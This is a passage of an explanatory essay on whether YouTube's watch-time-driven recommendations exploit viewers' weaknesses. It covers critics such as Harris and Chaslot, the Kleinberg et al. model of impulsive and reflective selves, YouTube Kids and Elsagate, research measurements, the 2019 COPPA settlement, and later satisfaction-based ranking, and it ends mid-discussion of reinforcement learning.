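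Tristan Harris studied at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab before Google bought his company in 2011, and he worked at Google as a design ethicist until 2016. In *How Technology is Hijacking Your Mind*, Harris (2016) listed ten ways technology companies use people's psychological weaknesses. Fortune (2016) called the essay "a compelling case". Only one of the ten mentions YouTube, for its autoplay. Harris said autoplay starts the next video without waiting for a conscious choice "in case you won't". He also said it produced a huge portion of traffic on sites that used it, but gave no figure.

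Harris said much more about YouTube at a US Senate hearing in June 2019, officially recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024). He described someone who means to watch one video and comes to two hours later, wondering what happened. He said YouTube keeps a "voodoo doll" of each viewer, made from past clicks and likes, and tests millions of videos on it to find which would keep the person watching longest.

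Apart from the doll metaphor, Harris's account is a fair description of the published 2016 system. Harris also said that recommendations drove 70% of YouTube's traffic, citing Neal Mohan, then its head of product. That figure does not show that recommendations exploit users' weaknesses, because it would be just as high if everyone were delighted with their recommendations.

Maggie Stanphill, who led Google's work on what it calls digital wellbeing, told the senators that most people had positive interactions with technology and could make healthy choices about it. For those who struggled, YouTube offered a record of time watched and an optional reminder to take a break.

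Guillaume Chaslot worked on YouTube's recommendations for some months before he left Google in 2013. Katzowitz reported in the Daily Dot that Chaslot said, "Watch time was the priority. Everything else was considered a distraction." This fits what Goodrow and Wojcicki say about the same period. Chaslot left before YouTube began using survey answers in its recommendations, so he could not speak from experience about what followed.

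Chaslot also wrote a program to see what YouTube recommended. According to The Guardian's *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (2018), the program searched for a topic, picked a video and followed the "Up next" suggestions through several layers. It had no viewing history, so it recorded YouTube's generic recommendations. This helped in studying which videos YouTube promoted, Chaslot's main concern, but it could not show whether YouTube's software had found a particular viewer's weaknesses.

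### Five alleged weak points

These authors and their successors proposed five weak points that a feed might use: unpredictable rewards, a preference for the present, acceptance of defaults, missing stopping points and curiosity. The psychology behind each is fairly sound, but the evidence that it applies to YouTube is much stronger for some than for others.

Unpredictable rewards are the most famous of the five and have the weakest link to YouTube. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals pressed a lever fast and persistently if food arrived after an unpredictable number of presses. Harris compared this to refreshing a feed. YouTube viewers who reload the home page or swipe to another Short don't know whether they will like what comes up, but neither do people who turn the page of a magazine. Slot machine designers choose how often the machine pays out, whereas YouTube's 2016 system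 ranked videos by predicted watch time and gave no credit for unpredictability.

Jonathan Morrow, a psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, makes a bolder claim in the Michigan Public article. He says apps identify what people want and then hold it back, offering something close so that people keep looking. The 2016 ranking network scored each video separately, with no benefit from saving a good one for later. Engineers could still have kept a change that had this effect if it raised watch time in a live test, but Morrow gives no evidence that they did. Schüll's gamblers don't fit the theory well either, since many of them valued the steady rhythm of play more than the chance of a prize.

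There is more direct evidence that people favour the present, including a 2009 study of film rentals. Milkman and colleagues found that customers of an online DVD service kept documentaries and other improving films longer than action films before returning them. They had wanted the documentary when they ordered it, but each evening they felt like watching something else. A YouTube viewer who saves a lecture for later and puts on a comedy clip is doing the same thing. The feed always has something enjoyable to watch now, and the viewer doesn't feel the effects of lost sleep until the next day.

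Some people do want help with self-control. Stanphill told the Senate that night-time phone use fell by 27% among people who used Wind Down, an Android feature that removes colour from the screen at bedtime. They had chosen the feature, so they may have had more trouble stopping than most people, or more determination to stop. But a preference for the present gives an advantage to anything enjoyable within reach, including a novel on the bedside table, so it does not show that YouTube's software targets the weakness.

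Autoplay is a default, so research on defaults applies closely to it. Madrian and Shea showed in 2001 that far more employees of an American company joined its pension plan when it enrolled them automatically and let them leave than when they had to sign up. Autoplay differs in that viewers can stop a video with one tap and have the chance to do so every few minutes, while people can put off pension paperwork for years. It is still reasonable to expect autoplay to increase viewing. Whether viewers mind the increase is a separate question, which researchers tested in later experiments.

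The argument about stopping points relies heavily on a soup experiment. In *Bottomless bowls* (2005), Wansink and colleagues gave soup to 54 people at a table where two of the four bowls slowly refilled without the diners noticing. Harris cited the result that people with these bowls ate 73% more, and said tech companies exploit the same principle. Journals later retracted several of Wansink's other papers, and a blog post, *Did that bottomless soup bowl experiment ever happen* (2019), discussed whether he had run the study at all. One reason to think he had was the amount of tedious detail he gave about the equipment, including a failed trial in which chicken noodle soup clogged the tubes.

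The effect seems to be real but smaller. FORRT's *Bottomless Bowls*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, reports that Lopez and colleagues (2024) repeated the study and found that people with refilling bowls ate 32% more. But the diners did not know their bowls were being refilled, whereas YouTube viewers can see one video end and another begin. The experiment supports the general idea that people use visible endings to decide when they have had enough, but it provides little evidence about how much longer they watch when a feed has no end.

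The economist George Loewenstein argued in 1994 that people feel curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Titles and thumbnails, the still images that advertise videos, can easily open such a gap. Misleading ones won clicks until YouTube reduced the reward for them in 2012 by switching to ranking videos by watch time. But a creator can also promise an answer in the title and withhold it until the last minute of the video. People who stay for the answer add to watch time whether or not they enjoyed the wait, so the new ranking could reward this tactic.

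### How software could find a weakness by itself

Harris concedes that some of the products he compares to slot machines came to work that way by accident. He points out that nobody designed email to work like a slot machine, and nobody profits when people check an empty inbox. A recommender that selects for minutes watched could also exploit a weakness without being designed to, as in the earlier example of tired viewers late at night.

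A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that the minutes a video gets come partly from how much people enjoy it and partly from how hard they find it to stop, and that these two parts are unrelated, follow bell curves and vary equally from video to video. If software keeps the top 1% of videos by total minutes, those videos will average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on both parts. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values spread.) If the software could instead select the top 1% for enjoyment alone, those videos would average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean for enjoyment and be no harder than average to stop.

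The size of the effect depends on how much videos differ in how hard they are to stop. If this varied half as much as enjoyment, the selected videos would be 2.4 standard deviations above the mean for enjoyment and 1.2 above it for being hard to stop. If all videos were equally hard to stop, selection would have no such effect. The danger is therefore real for any system that selects videos by minutes watched, but its size on YouTube cannot be determined from this argument.

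Two features of YouTube could make the effect larger. The software selects videos for each viewer separately, so it can favour whatever that person finds hard to resist, whether gossip or chess. Creators also see which of their videos hold people longest and make more like them, which gives the software more of these videos to choose from. A recommender might also change people's tastes, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

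### Two selves

Economists and computer scientists later expressed the critics' argument mathematically. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes that a platform aims only to make its users happy, and shows that it can still go wrong if it judges their happiness by how long they stay.

A feed can get more watch time while leaving the viewer worse off. Suppose all clips are the same length, and whatever else a viewer might do in that time is worth 2 to her. Feed A keeps her watching for 5 clips worth 3 each, so she gains 1 per clip and ends up 5 better off. Feed B keeps her watching for 20 clips worth 1 each, so she loses 1 per clip and ends up 20 worse off. Feed B gets four times as much watch time as feed A.

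To explain why anyone would sit through feed B, Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. They model a person as having an impulsive self, which reaches for the next crisp, and a reflective self, which judges how many are enough. They treat the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants.

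In the model, a viewer watches one clip after another. If a clip appeals to her impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, her reflective self decides. The result depends on four quantities:

- *v*, the average value of a clip to the reflective self while it still wants to watch
- *W*, the value of what she would otherwise do in the time one clip takes
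- *q*, the span of her interest, which is the chance after each clip that her reflective self still wants more
- *p*, the "moreishness" of the clips, which is the chance that a clip appeals to her impulsive self

Her visit has two phases. The first lasts until her reflective self has had enough. If the chance of this is one in five after each clip (*q* = 0.8), it takes five clips on average, and in general it takes 1 ÷ (1 − *q*). In the second phase she gets nothing from the clips but keeps watching until one fails to appeal to her impulsive self, which takes *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) further clips on average. Each of these costs her *W*, because she could have been doing something else. Adding the phases gives:

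clips watched = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

net value to her = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing what usually happens afterwards. If the expected net value is below zero, the user stays away. The table shows the results for *v* = 3, *W* = 2 and *q* = 0.8 as the clips become harder to stop watching and nothing else changes.

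| Moreishness (*p*) | Clips she wants | Extra clips | Clips watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | +3 |
| 0.67 | 5 | 2 | 7 | +1 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measured only clips watched would see steady improvement down to the fourth row, where the viewer gets nothing out of her visits, and after that she would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the viewer with a net value of exactly zero.

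She would also watch seven clips on average if nothing were moreish but her interest lasted longer (*q* = 0.857), and she would then be better off by 7 instead of 1. Engineers comparing these two versions of the feed by average visit length would see no difference.

Moreishness is not always bad, because a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose that *v* rises with moreishness, from 3 towards 4.6. At *p* = 0.5 the viewer watches 6 clips and gains 7, compared with 5 from clips with no moreishness. A platform that maximised viewing would raise *p* to about 0.86, where she watches almost 11 clips and gains nothing.

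Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising viewing can go wrong in only two ways. Either the feed becomes more moreish than is best for the viewer, or it holds her interest for longer with clips of lower value. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The example closely resembles the bow-tie problem that Goodrow set his colleagues, but Kleinberg and colleagues give the opposite answer. They thank Goodrow, among others, for comments on the paper.

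In the model, autoplay raises *p* because it gives the reflective self fewer chances to take over. Having to pick the next video interrupts the impulse, but the list of thumbnails can set off a new one. If each thumbnail independently has a 10% chance of doing this, a list of 5 has a 41% chance and a list of 20 has an 88% chance. According to the paper, YouTube with autoplay on has both features, since the next video starts by itself while other thumbnails compete for attention.

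The model is theoretical, and the paper does not estimate *p* or any other quantity for YouTube. The model leaves out habits that build up over weeks. It also assumes that people foresee how a visit will go, so nobody in the model would keep opening feed B. A viewer could lose 20 night after night only by repeating the mistake that Harris described to the Senate, thinking that this time will be different.

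### Objections and replies

Many economists would object that choices show what people want. A viewer who disliked her evenings on YouTube could close the app, and nobody else can better judge what those evenings were worth to her. Goodrow's case for watch time rests on the same idea. Harris answers that an option can exist and still be hard to take, so the effort each choice requires matters. Kleinberg and colleagues go deeper, arguing that people sometimes choose things they don't want, as the crisp-eater does.

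Their model partly supports the objection. If people can foresee how their visits will go, the fact that they keep opening YouTube shows that it leaves them better off than staying away would. It does not show that they wanted every clip, or that another feed would not have served them much better. The objector can still ask why the reflective self should count as the real one, since someone may plan a worthy evening and be right to abandon the plan. The paper assumes an answer without arguing for it. But preferring viewers' considered judgment to their late-night behaviour is less presumptuous than letting a critic decide what they should watch.

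One objection is that people have called earlier media addictive too. German critics in the eighteenth century warned of *Lesesucht*, an addiction to reading, and Marie Winn described television as addictive in her 1977 book *The Plug-In Drug*. Few people now worry that children read too many novels. This history is a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence, but some warnings are right, as the gamblers Schüll studied show. YouTube also differs from novels and television channels, which give everyone the same content, because its ranking was trained to choose what would keep each person watching.

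Others object to the word "addiction". Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, dispute that their products are addictive. The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder but has no equivalent for watching videos. To diagnose gaming disorder, a clinician looks for loss of control, priority over other activities and continued play despite harm. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally last at least a year. Someone who watches for three hours a night but keeps a job and a marriage would fall well short of similar criteria for watching videos.

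The objection is right that "addiction" is the wrong word for ordinary overuse, and critics who use it that way weaken their own case. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid the word for *p* because their model, unlike economists' models of addiction, leaves out how past use changes the way people feel later, both with the substance and without it. But showing that few heavy viewers are addicts does not answer the main charge, because a feed can exploit a weakness in people who are nowhere near a diagnosis. If millions of people spent an extra forty minutes watching and wished they had slept instead, that would be a real harm, even if none of them needed treatment.

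The last objection is that a dull feed also fails its users. If engineers removed everything that appealed to impulse, they would remove much of what makes YouTube worth opening, and people would learn less and laugh less. Kleinberg and colleagues agree. A platform that aimed only to minimise regret could succeed by driving everyone away, since nobody regrets time on a service they never use. Platforms should keep recommending videos that people value on reflection and be slower to recommend those that appeal to impulse, without banning them.

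It is hard to tell which videos are which, but the paper suggests several ways to do so. A platform can survey people after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the videos are probably both valuable and moreish. The platform can also add breaks and see whether people leave as soon as they get one. Finally, it can check whether the number of visitors rises or falls as visits get longer, because people tend to stay away from a feed when they can't control how long they watch.

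The figures Goodrow gave in 2015 favour YouTube by this last test, since the number of daily viewers was growing much faster than the time each of them spent. But smartphones were spreading quickly in those years and would have brought in new viewers anyway.

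## From 2015 to 2019: the launch of YouTube Kids and the videos made to hold children's attention

Most of those critics were thinking of adults, who can plan to watch one video and later regret watching more. Small children were watching YouTube too, and on 23 February 2015 the company launched YouTube Kids, an app for them, in the United States. Shimrit Ben-Yair, who managed the project, said parents were constantly asking YouTube to become a better place for children. She also called family-friendly videos "a booming business", according to the Center for Digital Democracy's *Request for Investigation into Google’s Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2015), a complaint that advocates filed six weeks after the launch.

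### How the first version worked

YouTube (2015) presented YouTube Kids as Google's first product designed from the start for small children. Apple's store listed the app for children aged five and under. It had large pictures, and voice search for children who couldn't yet type. The home screen sorted videos into Shows, Music, Learning and Explore. The company suggested that parents "let the app be the bad guy" by setting a timer that alerted the child when the session was over. Parents could also switch off search and mute the background music.

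When a video ended in YouTube Kids, another from the same channel started automatically unless somebody intervened. After a child had watched several videos, a "Recommended" category appeared with similar ones. The app also had a timer for stopping, but it worked only if a parent set it. YouTube later changed the app's autoplay and timer settings.

At launch, YouTube told parents that turning off search would limit children to "just the pre-selected videos available on the home screen". By autumn, YouTube said that algorithms chose the videos in the app's four categories and people then reviewed them, but that algorithms alone chose search results and recommendations. Recommendations also continued when search was off, so turning it off did not restrict children to reviewed videos. These later descriptions appear in the Campaign for a Commercial Free Childhood and Center for Digital Democracy's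 *Supplement to Request for Investigation* (2015), filed that November, by which time more than ten million American families had downloaded the app.

### Adverts that looked like programmes

YouTube Kids was free and carried short adverts before or after some videos. In April 2015 a coalition of children's and consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate the app. Josh Golin of the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, later renamed Fairplay, said it "exploits children's developmental vulnerabilities" (Fairplay, *Advocates File FTC Complaint Against Google’s YouTube Kids*, 2015).

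Children under about five are vulnerable because they can't tell adverts from programmes. Slightly older children can, but they don't understand that adverts are meant to sell them something. American television rules have long required a clear separation between adverts and programmes, and the groups found none on parts of the app. McDonald's had its own channel, where a child could choose a Happy Meal commercial as if it were a cartoon. In another video, almost eight minutes long, a woman opened a giant egg with the McDonald's arches on it and played with the toys inside.

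Good psychological evidence supported this charge of exploitation, but it concerned children's vulnerability to persuasion rather than their difficulty in stopping watching. The groups described autoplay but did not object to it. They asked how the app chose its recommendations because they suspected that Google was tracking children without their parents' consent.

A YouTube spokeswoman replied that the groups had not contacted the company and that YouTube strongly disagreed with them, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. The law firm Mintz (2015) thought the groups' argument would call into question any free video service that relies on advertising, including network television, and would face serious free-speech objections.

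In May the groups also charged that the app's filter did not work. Fairplay's *Advocates Charge Google with Deceiving Parents about Content on YouTube Kids* (2015) lists videos that reviewers had found in the app, including a parody of the gangster film *Casino* with *Sesame Street* characters and demonstrations of how to juggle knives and make a noose.

Google's original advertising policy, which banned adverts for food and drink, covered all advertisements in the app. By November, Google had narrowed it to those that companies paid YouTube to show, so a biscuit maker could still upload its television commercials to its own channel. Fairplay's *Advocates To FTC* (2015) reports that the groups found 47 commercials for Coca-Cola drinks and 31 for Oreos in the app. Both manufacturers had publicly promised not to market those products to children under 12.

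### What the ranking rewarded

YouTube's emphasis on watch time gave people a reason to combine short children's videos into long compilations. Suppose a studio has twenty songs, each three minutes long. YouTube shows the thumbnail of one song to 1,000 families, 50 play it, and the children watch for an average of two and a half minutes, which gives the studio 125 minutes of watch time. The studio then joins all twenty songs into an hour-long video. If 50 families in 1,000 play that and the children watch for an average of 20 minutes, the studio gets 1,000 minutes.

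Under the ranking formula that YouTube's engineers published in 2016, the compilation would score eight times as high as the single song, although joining the songs takes almost no work. A child who watched eight single songs in a row would spend the same 20 minutes, but each song's score would reflect only its own share of that time.

Makers of children's videos did behave this way. In *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (2017), James Bridle, a British artist and writer on technology, described compilations of nursery rhymes and cartoons that lasted more than an hour and whose makers advertised the length as an attraction. Bridle noted that the nursery-rhyme channel Little Baby Bum had received 13 billion views on 515 videos, an average of about 25 million each.

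In "surprise egg" videos, a pair of hands unwraps one toy egg after another. These videos may hold attention through curiosity, since viewers wonder what is inside each egg, find out within a minute or so and then see the next one. In advice to advertisers that was attached to the April 2015 complaint, Google credited the appeal of such unwrapping videos to "child-like anticipation". The videos could also earn their makers a lot of money, and in their November filing the groups cited a report that YouTube's highest earner of 2014 had made nearly $5 million by opening packages of Disney toys.

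Watch time was also a weaker safeguard with toddlers. It had worked against misleading videos because disappointed viewers stopped watching. A two-year-old cannot read the title, so cannot tell that the video doesn't match it, and may not know how to leave.

The watch-time objective explains only part of what these videos were like. One egg channel that Bridle mentioned began in 2010, two years before YouTube switched to watch time. Its titles were strings of brand names such as "Surprise Play Doh Eggs Peppa Pig Stamper Cars Pocoyo Minecraft Smurfs", which Bridle took to be an attempt to appear in search results and "Up next" lists. Keywords help software match one video with another, whatever the software is trained to maximise. Even Bounce Patrol, a channel with professional actors, performed song after song with titles of this kind. Bridle wrote that "even if you're a human, you have to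 end up impersonating the machine."

Bridle also suspected that automated accounts produced many of the views. If so, the totals overstate how much children watched. The 2016 formula describes the main site. YouTube told parents that automated systems picked the Kids app's recommendations, but its description of the app did not say what those systems were meant to optimise.

### The scandal of November 2017

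In early November 2017, the *New York Times* reported that a mother had found her three-year-old son watching "PAW Patrol Babies Pretend to Die Suicide by Annabelle Hypnotized" in the YouTube Kids app. GBH (2017), carrying an NPR report, said that some of the cartoon's characters died in the video. Bridle's essay, published within days, described imitations of the British cartoon *Peppa Pig* in which Peppa drinks bleach or eats her father, and one in which a dentist more or less tortures her before she turns into a series of robots and dances. People called the affair Elsagate, after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, who often appeared in such videos.

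Bridle argued that somebody or something was using YouTube to frighten and abuse children "automatically and at scale". The examples were real and nasty, and showed that the Kids app's filter had failed. But Bridle could not tell which videos were adult parodies, which were malicious and which came from people or programs combining popular keywords, and the essay did not count how many children saw them. The summary of a talk the following spring, *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube* (Bridle, 2018), went further and claimed that the makers "hack the brains of young children". Neither account offered evidence that frightening videos held children's attention longer than ordinary cartoons did. The software would have had to detect such a difference to favour videos for being frightening. An imitation could also do well just because it resembled a popular cartoon.

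Malik Ducard, YouTube's head of family content, called the inappropriate videos "the extreme needle in the haystack", according to *On YouTube Kids, Startling Videos Slip Past Filters*, text from the *Times* reposted on Dailymotion. Even if such videos were rare, they could still have affected many children. Business Insider's *YouTube is reportedly pointing kids to thousands of disturbing, violent, and inappropriate* put the app's audience at more than 11 million viewers a week, so a video that reached one in a thousand of them would reach 11,000.

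YouTube began to age-restrict videos that misused children's characters. Slashdot's *YouTube Says It Will Crack Down On Bizarre Videos Targeting Children*, quoting The Verge, explained that algorithms filtered the Kids app first and staff then reviewed flagged videos. On 22 November, Wright (2017) announced in *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that the company had also closed more than 50 channels and removed thousands of videos. Since June, it had stopped showing adverts on about 3.5 million videos, which took away the reason for making many of them.

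One of the closed channels was Toy Freaks, in which a father filmed his two daughters in gross or distressing situations. Bridle had listed it as the 68th most popular channel on YouTube, so not all the troubling videos were obscure. In April 2018, YouTube (2018) announced new options for parents, including collections of videos from partners it trusted. The company had acted against particular videos and channels and given parents more control, but had not announced any change to what its ranking system was trained to promote.

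### Two measurements of the main site

Two research teams soon tried to measure where YouTube's recommendations led viewers. Both studied the main site, because YouTube gave researchers no comparable access to data from the Kids app. Their results describe recommendations from 2018 and 2019, which YouTube has since changed a great deal.

For Pew Research Center's *Many Turn to YouTube for Children’s Content, News, How-To Lessons*, researchers used software to follow 174,117 chains of recommendations in July and August 2018. Each chain began with a video from one of 14,509 English-language channels with at least 250,000 subscribers. From each video, the software picked one of the top five recommendations at random, until the chain had five videos in all.

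| Position in the chain | Average length | Average views |
|---|---|---|
| Starting video | 9 min 31 s | just over 8 million |
| First recommendation | nearly 3 min longer | nearly 30 million |
| Last recommendation | nearly 15 min | more than 40 million |

The increase in length is what one would expect from a system that ranked by minutes watched. But the study had no human viewers, so it could not show that people stayed longer, let alone longer than they wanted. A few hour-long compilations can also raise the average length considerably. Part of the jump in views arose because some chains started from a channel's newest uploads, which had had little time to collect views.

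Nick Seaver, an anthropologist who studies recommender systems, pointed out in an article carried by ArtsJournal (2018) that the software had no viewing history. The findings might therefore not apply to an ordinary user.

Children's videos made up 11 of the 50 videos that YouTube recommended most often, and the most recommended of all was a compilation of nursery rhymes. Another children's video went from about 34,000 views to nearly 30 million during the six weeks, though Pew Research Center could not tell whether the recommendations had caused the rise. In the survey published with the study, 61% of parents who let a child aged 11 or under watch YouTube said the child had come across something unsuitable there. Pew did not ask whether this was on the main site or in the Kids app.

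In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (2019), Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues tried to estimate how often a toddler would come across such a video. They labelled thousands of videos by hand and trained a classifier to recognise inappropriate ones from their titles, tags, thumbnails and statistics. They then simulated a toddler who searches for a children's topic, opens one of the top ten results and follows random recommendations for ten steps. The team published two versions of the study, with very different results.

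| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled videos | 3,120 | 4,797 |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 82.8% | 84.3% |
| Share of collected videos classed as inappropriate | 8.6% | 1.05% (Elsagate topics), 0.45% (other children's topics) |
| Simulated visits that met one | 45% | 3.5% (Elsagate topics), 1.3% (other children's topics) |

The later, much less alarming figure has better support than the 45% figure. When disturbing videos are rare, a classifier that is wrong about one time in six can easily flag more harmless videos than disturbing ones. For the later version, the researchers inspected all 338 videos that the classifier had flagged during the simulated visits and confirmed that 84.6% were disturbing.

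The later figure is probably too low. The team checked 300 of the 176,619 videos that the classifier had passed as appropriate and found that 1.6% were disturbing. If that share held for the rest, the classifier missed about ten disturbing videos for every one it found. At that rate, about 15% of ten-step visits would include at least one disturbing video that it missed. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only about five disturbing videos. The true figure for these searches was probably between the team's two published figures.

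The first version also defined "disturbing" broadly. The term covered sexual hints and child abuse, but also injections, children driving and people eating large portions of junk food, if the video was for toddlers.

The study offers little support for the idea that recommendations drew children towards worse and worse videos. The simulated toddler came across most of the inappropriate videos soon after the search that began each visit. A random recommendation from an appropriate video on an Elsagate topic led to an inappropriate one about 0.6% of the time, which is lower than the 1.05% of videos in that set that were inappropriate. Suitable videos on those topics also had substantially more views than disturbing ones.

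YouTube was slow to remove disturbing videos. By May 2019, only 20.5% of the videos that Papadamou and colleagues had labelled as disturbing were gone, an average of two and a half years after upload. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022), a follow-up using data from mid-2021, found that only about 5% of accounts with reported disturbing videos had no public videos left.

### The settlement of 2019

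The FTC's main case over children on YouTube concerned privacy. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. In April 2018, 22 advocacy groups complained that YouTube was collecting such information without consent, according to Willkie's *YouTube settles COPPA complaint for $170 million* (2019). The information included persistent identifiers, which are codes that let a company recognise the same person over time and across websites.

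The FTC and the New York Attorney General alleged that YouTube had used tracking codes to follow viewers of children's channels and show them adverts. YouTube's terms excluded children under 13 from the main site, but the company had boasted to advertisers of its popularity with children, according to ETCentric's *Google Will Pay $170 Million in Record COPPA Settlement* (2019). Google agreed on 4 September 2019 to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York, according to the FTC's *Google and YouTube Will Pay Record $170 Million for Alleged Violations* (2019).

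From January 2020, everyone who uploaded a video had to state whether it was "made for kids". CDRinfo's *Youtube Implements New Measures to Better Protect Kids’ Privacy, Combat Harassment* explains that YouTube would treat data from anyone watching a video marked this way as coming from a child, whatever the viewer's age. YouTube also stopped showing personalised adverts on these videos. The law firm Kelley Drye noted that the company had to stop using the children's data it had already collected.

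Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One, Rebecca Slaughter, wanted a technical safeguard to make sure targeted advertising to children stopped, according to EPIC's *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children’s Privacy* (2019). Joseph Simons and Christine Wilson, who voted for the settlement, replied that it was almost certainly better than anything the agency could have won in court. Wilson noted in Axios' *FTC unveils $170 million YouTube settlement* (2019) that the penalty was almost 30 times the previous record under the law.

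The settlement did not address how long children spent watching, because the law behind it governs what information companies may collect about them. YouTube could comply fully and still show a four-year-old nursery-rhyme compilations all afternoon. Adverts that do not use personal data usually sell for less, so each minute of children's viewing probably earned YouTube and the video makers less than before, but they still earned more when children watched for longer.

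## From 2018 to 2026: satisfaction surveys, long-term rewards and language models in the ranking

The 2019 settlement did not change the ranking system, but YouTube was already changing what the system rewarded. In *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, Bergen and Shaw (2019) report a spokeswoman's statement that the company had altered its recommendation software in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Watch time remained as one part of a more complicated objective, which papers by Google's engineers roughly describe.

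### What viewers say a video was worth

Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had introduced two new internal measures of success since 2017. One was the total time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments, so it counted more of their time than watch time had. The other was "quality watch time", which was meant to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones, though the company had not yet decided how to calculate it. Both measures affected search results, adverts and creators' pay as well as recommendations. YouTube would not discuss them or say whether it had stopped using watch time.

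Goodrow described a more settled version in his September 2021 account for YouTube. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. Time spent on a video the viewer rates four or five counts as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never get a survey or don't answer it, so engineers train a model on the answers they have to predict everyone else's. They keep some real answers out of the training and check the model's predictions against them.

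If 100 people each watch a ten-minute video to the end, the total watch time is 1,000 minutes. If the model predicts that 70 of them would give the video four or five stars, 700 of those minutes count as valued watch time.

Goodrow's position had changed since 2012. In *Stretch*, he had said that a viewer who watched more minutes was happier by definition. When a user later asked him whether it was better for someone to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one, he said it depended on which video the viewer would find more satisfying (Tubefilter, 2021).

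The surveys have an important gap because each star rating covers only one video. The neighbour who meant to be asleep by half past ten could honestly give each of her plumbing videos five stars. All three hours would then count as valued, and YouTube would have to ask about the evening as a whole to learn that she regretted most of it.

Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, described a different problem to Bergen and Shaw. Loyal fans click "like" and fill in glowing surveys whatever they are watching, so a channel with extreme political views can score very well. YouTube accepts this point, at least for news and information. Goodrow wrote that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. People therefore rate samples of such videos for accuracy and harm, and YouTube trains a model on their ratings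 and demotes the videos the model flags. Goodrow said this cut the watch time that such videos got from recommendations to non-subscribers by 70% in the United States. YouTube will overrule watch time and survey results when it thinks a video is harmful, but Goodrow described no similar rule for viewing that goes on too long.

### Several predictions, one score

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2019) described a new ranker for the list of recommendations beside a video. The 2016 ranker had predicted only watch time per impression. For each candidate video, the new one predicted measures of engagement, including clicks and time spent watching, and measures of satisfaction, including likes, ratings and dismissals.

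One neural network made all these predictions. This is efficient, but training it for one task can make it worse at another. A lurid thumbnail, for example, helps to predict a click but is of little use in predicting whether the viewer will like the video. The engineers therefore gave the network several sub-networks, called experts, and the network learned a separate mixture of them for each prediction. The system then combined the predictions into a final score. Tim Elfrink (2019), in *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*, noted that the paper did not define the exact objective function.

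The simplest way to combine predictions is to multiply each by a weight and add them up. Here is an invented example with two videos and two predictions:

| | Celebrity gossip | Pottery lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted minutes watched | 12 | 8 |
| Predicted chance of a good rating | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score if a good rating is worth 5 minutes | 12 + 2.5 = 14.5 | 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 |
| Score if a good rating is worth 20 minutes | 12 + 10 = 22 | 8 + 18 = 26 |

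The gossip ranks first with the lower weight and the pottery with the higher one, because the order flips when a good rating is worth more than 10 minutes. In both cases YouTube could truthfully say that its ranking takes account of satisfaction, and it has not published the real weights. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers as evidence that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Mozilla may be right, but the paper lists the ranking's objectives without their weights, so it isn't enough to establish that engagement comes first.

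The satisfaction signals also depend on people giving them. In a survey of 300 American adults for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed.

Zhao and colleagues also corrected for position. People click more on whatever is at the top of a list, so a system that learns from clicks can overrate videos because it ranked them highly before. Suppose any video gets twice as many clicks in first place as in fifth. Video A, always shown first, gets 8 clicks per 100 showings, while video B, always shown fifth, gets 5. A has the higher click rate, but B is more attractive, since it would get 10 in first place. The engineers added a small side network to learn how much position contributed to each click, so that the main network could learn how much the video itself contributed. The system leaves out the position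 effect when it ranks new candidates.

The engineers reported that these changes substantially improved recommendations in live tests. The new design let YouTube weight satisfaction heavily in the ranking, but didn't require the company to do so.

### Rewards that arrive later

This ranker scored each candidate video by the response to it, without counting what people watched next. Engineers used reinforcement learning to add later viewing to the objective. This method trains software to choose actions that increase the total reward over time.

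Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, applied the method to one of YouTube's candidate generators. (REINFORCE is the name of a standard algorithm from 1992.) A recommendation that the viewer ignored earned nothing. One that they clicked earned an immediate reward, *r*, which depended on what they did. The software then added the rewards that followed over the next 4 to 10 hours, shrinking each by a discount factor, *γ*, a number between 0 and 1:

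total reward = *r₀* + *γr₁* + *γ²r₂* + …

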